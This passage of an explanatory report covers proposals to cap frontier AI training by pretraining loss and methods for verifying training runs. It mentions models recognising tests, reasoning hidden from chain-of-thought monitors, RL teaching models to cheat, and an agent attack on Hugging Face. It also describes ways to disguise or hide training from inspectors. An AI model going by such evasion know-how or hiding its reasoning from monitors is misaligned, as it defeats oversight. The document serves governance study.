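A benchmark that was hard for GPT-2 is useless once models answer every question correctly, but developers can keep measuring loss on the same text for years. Pachocki also argues that important new abilities tend to emerge as loss falls, and that nobody knows in advance which ones. He expects more to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A limit based on loss would make developers slow down before a new danger appeared, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

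Loss is also useful for a review before training because developers can forecast it from the planned compute and data, then measure it throughout pretraining. A company that had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70 could plan a smaller run, or stop a run as its loss approached the limit. By contrast, most tests of a model's abilities as an agent have to wait until after reinforcement learning (RL).

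Pachocki would keep each limit in place until developers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as loss falls, so it makes sense to tie the limits to such a milestone. But he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

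Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest possible loss is unknown. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the loss can't reach zero. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove a quarter of the loss that a model could still eliminate, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Limits spaced evenly at 0.8, 0.7 and so on could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

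### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the loss curve of the company's Claude models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and offers to work on shared measures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

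Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

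This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki had already conceded the point about reasoning models and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He and Kaplan therefore disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest.

Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z and so assigns it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could use subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, for example if a developer has a genuine reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

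Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more RL, which risks teaching models to cheat. Larger pretrained models may also be safer in some respects. On Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, the results were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes these scores harder to interpret. He also accepts part of OpenAI's argument, because better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

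### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their perplexity stays the same. He fitted a linear model that predicts the 19 models' capability scores from their perplexity and release dates. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best models with public weights. The uncertainty range for that percentage is 35% to 75%.

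If the same ratio held for the leading developers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially because companies under a cap would put more effort into RL. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then design stronger systems despite the cap.

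Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company barred from training a model below 0.70 could still look for better training methods and save them for later. If the industry then raised the limit, or a thief sold the methods to a company outside the agreement, capabilities could jump. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They still support a cap on perplexity, even in its current form, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

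### What an outsider would need to verify a figure

Suppose a developer reports that its newest model has a loss of 0.71, just above an agreed minimum of 0.70. To check this, an outside evaluator would need access to the base model before RL, and evidence that the developer built its current products from that model rather than a better one. The evaluator would also need a test text that the developer had not seen. Ivanov used material from after every model's training cutoff, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. OpenAI's code is less suitable, because OpenAI could hardly give it to every rival and its own engineers would always know it best.

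The test is then simple to run, but it measures only the model's behavior, and the developer may have deliberately made the model worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. Embedded evaluators want this kind of access, but OpenAI's published agreements with them do not clearly provide it. The evaluator would have to check computing records to rule out a second, unreported base model.

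### Other things that developers could limit

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures in which developers would track capability scores after RL, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, admit embedded evaluators and wait before using a new model to build its successor. Task-based tests measure something closer to the abilities people worry about, but they go out of date, models may recognise them, and they usually require a finished model.

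Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it has become a poor guide to how capable a model is. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many with far less. That figure is the threshold for a frontier model in California's law, so a limit based on FLOP could miss some very capable models.

A limit on automated research would address recursive self-improvement more directly. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Developers could agree, for example, that AI may lead no more than half of such work until monitoring improves. But they would need a common definition of "leading" a project, and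 a company could stay under the limit by having an employee approve plans the model wrote.

Anthropic also reported that safety work used 6% of its research computing in one week of July. Developers could agree on a minimum share of computing for safety research instead of a maximum level of capability, though they would then have to decide which work counts as safety research.

### Objections to slowing down, and to merely slowing down

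Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Infobae notes that OpenAI's revenue had reportedly stalled when it called for limits, and that a company loses business if it slows down alone but not if its competitors slow down too. That incentive is real, but a sincere company would also have it, so preferring a common rule is weak evidence about motive. The preference does make the agreement look suspicious under antitrust law.

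Others think the danger is less urgent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts predict. If he is right, developers may have more time to agree on a good limit. But agents don't need to be able to replace a research team to be dangerous, as their attack on Hugging Face showed.

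The most influential objection is that China could catch up. Amodei himself writes, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days per model, so four models would use up about six months of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace.

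They might not keep it, however. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, and they would have less to learn from if American developers slowed down. It expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if computing or automated research is restricted. Qian doubts that any lead would reassure Washington. When she asked people there how far ahead the country needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

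Those who want to stop development entirely object that a rising limit still ends in superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi argues that the least bad plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all, because the alternatives either hand control to AI or are too unstable to last. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks whether Amodei, who rejects a pause, would support an indefinite one that included every relevant country, since Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies only if democracies pause alone.

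The leaders of both companies say they would stop in some circumstances, but neither company has said what evidence would persuade it to stop.

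## Checking a training run from computing records and hardware

A developer could hide a training run from embedded evaluators by never mentioning it, but it would still have to do the computing. Engineers estimate the computing for pretraining with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

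If each chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the run takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would need 29 days.

### What a large run leaves behind

A developer has to buy or rent those chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a price of about $25,000 for an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, and servers and networking roughly double that. At those prices, suppliers would see orders worth about $5 billion. If the developer rented the chips at $2 an hour each, its cloud provider would bill it about $140 million.

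The chips would also draw 110 megawatts of electricity for a month, based on the figure of 1,100 watts per chip, including overhead, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Rahman considers data centres of this size impossible to hide, because outsiders can find them through satellite images and the power grid.

However, the leading developers own such data centres openly and also use them to serve customers. A rival or regulator needs to know what the chips were doing, and the developer will not want to reveal its code and data to prove it.

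*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an outsider's task into confirming that the runs a developer declared took place as described and confirming that there were no others.

### Shavit's proposal

The most complete early plan for doing both comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It works as follows:

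1. Governments keep a register of who owns each high-end AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly stops work and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the weights but would no longer match if anyone altered them.
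3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights.
5. The two sides test the transcript on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run followed the rules, without seeing the data.

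The timing in the second step has to be random, because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could swap in the weights of a harmless model.

This system could enforce a rule requiring a review before every large run. Inspectors would match each transcript to an approval and treat any unapproved run as a violation. Shavit also suggests that the chips log a hash of the planned data and settings when training starts. A developer could add a hash of its safety case, which would let outsiders confirm, without reading the document, that it existed by then and hasn't been changed since.

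### How many chips inspectors need to check

If a developer uses a tenth of its chips for a secret run, checking one chip at random has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. For 44 checks this is just under 1%, so inspectors would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips the developer misuses, and hardly at all on how many it owns. Forty-four checks work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. But if the developer misuses only 1% of its chips, inspectors need 459 checks for the same confidence.

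This calculation assumes that every misused chip has logged something. In Shavit's example, a chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of saving them at least once in 30 days. The inspectors would then need 47 checks instead of 44.

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a developer avoid detection. The developer could do the 29-day run on 10,000 of its million chips instead of 100,000, but the run would take about 290 days. If inspectors made 44 checks a month, they would make about 440 in that time and still have an almost 99% chance of finding a misused chip, though perhaps only late in the run.

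Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within a month of its end. With 10 million chips in use, they would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises as the world acquires more and faster chips.

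How much certainty to demand is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues from this history that in AI, too, more assurance may mean exposing more valuable secrets. Shavit's trusted cluster reduces this problem, but rivals would first have to agree on who builds and guards it.

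### Proof of training data

Shavit left open how inspectors would recognise a forged transcript. They could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure that solves this problem a "proof of training data". Such a proof lets a developer convince a checker that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

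One of their tools uses a quirk of training, which is that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. They measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Inspectors can check whether a developer trained a model on the data it claims to have used by measuring memorisation, which is the model's loss on unseen text minus its loss on a given passage. If these losses are 3.0 and 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. If a developer claims to have used data that it did not use, this peak will be missing. Inspectors need only a small sample of the data to look for the peak, so they can test every part of the run and repeat the training only where something looks wrong.

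A cleverer forger could start from the finished weights and work backwards to invent an innocent-looking training history. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Their checks can use as little as 1.3% of the computing in the original run.

They acknowledge that their methods are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. This is a serious weakness if the concern is a handful of documents about pathogens, but it matters less to a regulator checking whether a month-long run was the one the developer declared.

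### Working prototypes

Repeating part of a run does not normally give exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and different chips use different orders. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which a forger may be able to exploit.

The company Gensyn removed these discrepancies for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every operation so that anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No single person could repeat the whole run on one machine, but many people could each check a few steps.

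The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, about five times as long as optimised training would have taken. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept that slowdown, which would stretch a 29-day run to almost five months. Open-1B was also far smaller than a frontier run. The formula gives about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for its 400 billion training tokens, roughly 1/26,000 of a run at California's threshold. Gensyn could let the public check the run because it had no secrets to protect.

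*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with lower overhead that keeps the training technique private. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed record and repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. With a 19% increase, a 29-day run would take about 35 days.

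The practical version is only as secure as the program that signs the record, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it. This assumption may be reasonable for a researcher who wants to prove a result to colleagues, but it is much bolder for a company with hundreds of security engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

### Recognising training from electricity use

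Neither prototype can rule out a second training run on other chips. To rule that out, inspectors need to determine what a chip is doing when its owner says it is idle or serving customers.

Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that uses these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on several generations of Nvidia chips. But the chips' owner controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay old ones while the chips do something else.

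An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The step in which training adjusts the weights was especially easy to recognise.

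They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The best disguise mixed small adjustments to a few parameters with ordinary use of the model, and the classifier recognised it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each adjustment raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, even when they worked.

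Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on permitted work. On an H200 GPU, the detector identified all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is not enough to estimate a reliable rate. But if the rate it implies is typical, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate. Monitoring 44 randomly chosen chips would produce about five an hour and still catch a developer that was misusing a tenth of its chips.

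A developer can also make the detector ignore training by secretly training while inspectors make the required initial recording of permitted work. In one test, 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of permitted work was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden run, with no sign that anything was wrong.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on each chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

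A developer could blur the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each cycle. The strongest version of this tactic hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the tactic also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. The results are promising, but the power readings came from a simulation, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

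### Hardware that does not exist yet

The firmware in Shavit's plan is not standard on today's chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that current chips provide few measurements that an outsider can trust and that a well-funded owner can modify the chips. Even if Nvidia added the firmware to new chips, developers would still have older ones without it.

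Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many employees know about a secret run and how loyal those employees are.

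Some designs have not been built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that a developer could later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. Other researchers want chips that would block a large run from starting until several parties have approved it. This would be the most direct way to enforce a review before training, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype. The designers would also have to decide what happens if a party does not respond.

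*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let data centres keep serving customers while inspectors confirmed that nobody was training.

### Runs that could escape notice

A developer might avoid detection by spreading a run over many small sites. Rahman simulated this with at most 16 H100s, or equivalent hardware, at each site and ordinary broadband connecting the sites. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, about three times the cost of using one site. Internet traffic might not reveal the run either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the computers in one distributed run, which trained INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates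 only once every 38 minutes.

At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same approach would need 4,706 sites and cost $3.8 billion. The resulting model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a single data centre. These figures are uncertain because the largest published run of this kind used about 1/200 as much computing. Rahman recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes and inspections as countermeasures. A large American developer would struggle to keep thousands of sites secret from its own staff and suppliers, and could cheat more easily by describing a large run in a known data centre as something else.

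Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given pretraining result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep covering such models, but smaller runs use fewer chips and are harder to find. By Shavit's figures for 10 million chips, lowering the threshold from about 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP raises the number of checks from about 6,000 a year to 77,000.

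RL is even harder to monitor. Much of the training data is generated during the run, so the developer cannot commit to it beforehand, as Shavit acknowledges. The chips do much the same work when a model attempts training tasks as when it answers customers, with weight updates in between. An RL run may therefore resemble the most effective disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, even if the developer is not trying to hide anything. The training that OpenAI paused in 2026 was mainly RL, and a power meter designed to detect the steady rhythm of pretraining might not have been able to confirm those pauses.

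### What computing records cannot show about a review

Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on FLOP, does not show that the rule reduces the danger. The same is true of a rule that requires a review. A hash can prove that a safety case existed on the day a run began, but not that the safety case was thorough.

Perfect computing records of the run that OpenAI stopped in September 2026 could have confirmed which model was training, on how many chips and for how long, but they would not have revealed the misconfigured network that undermined the run's safety case.
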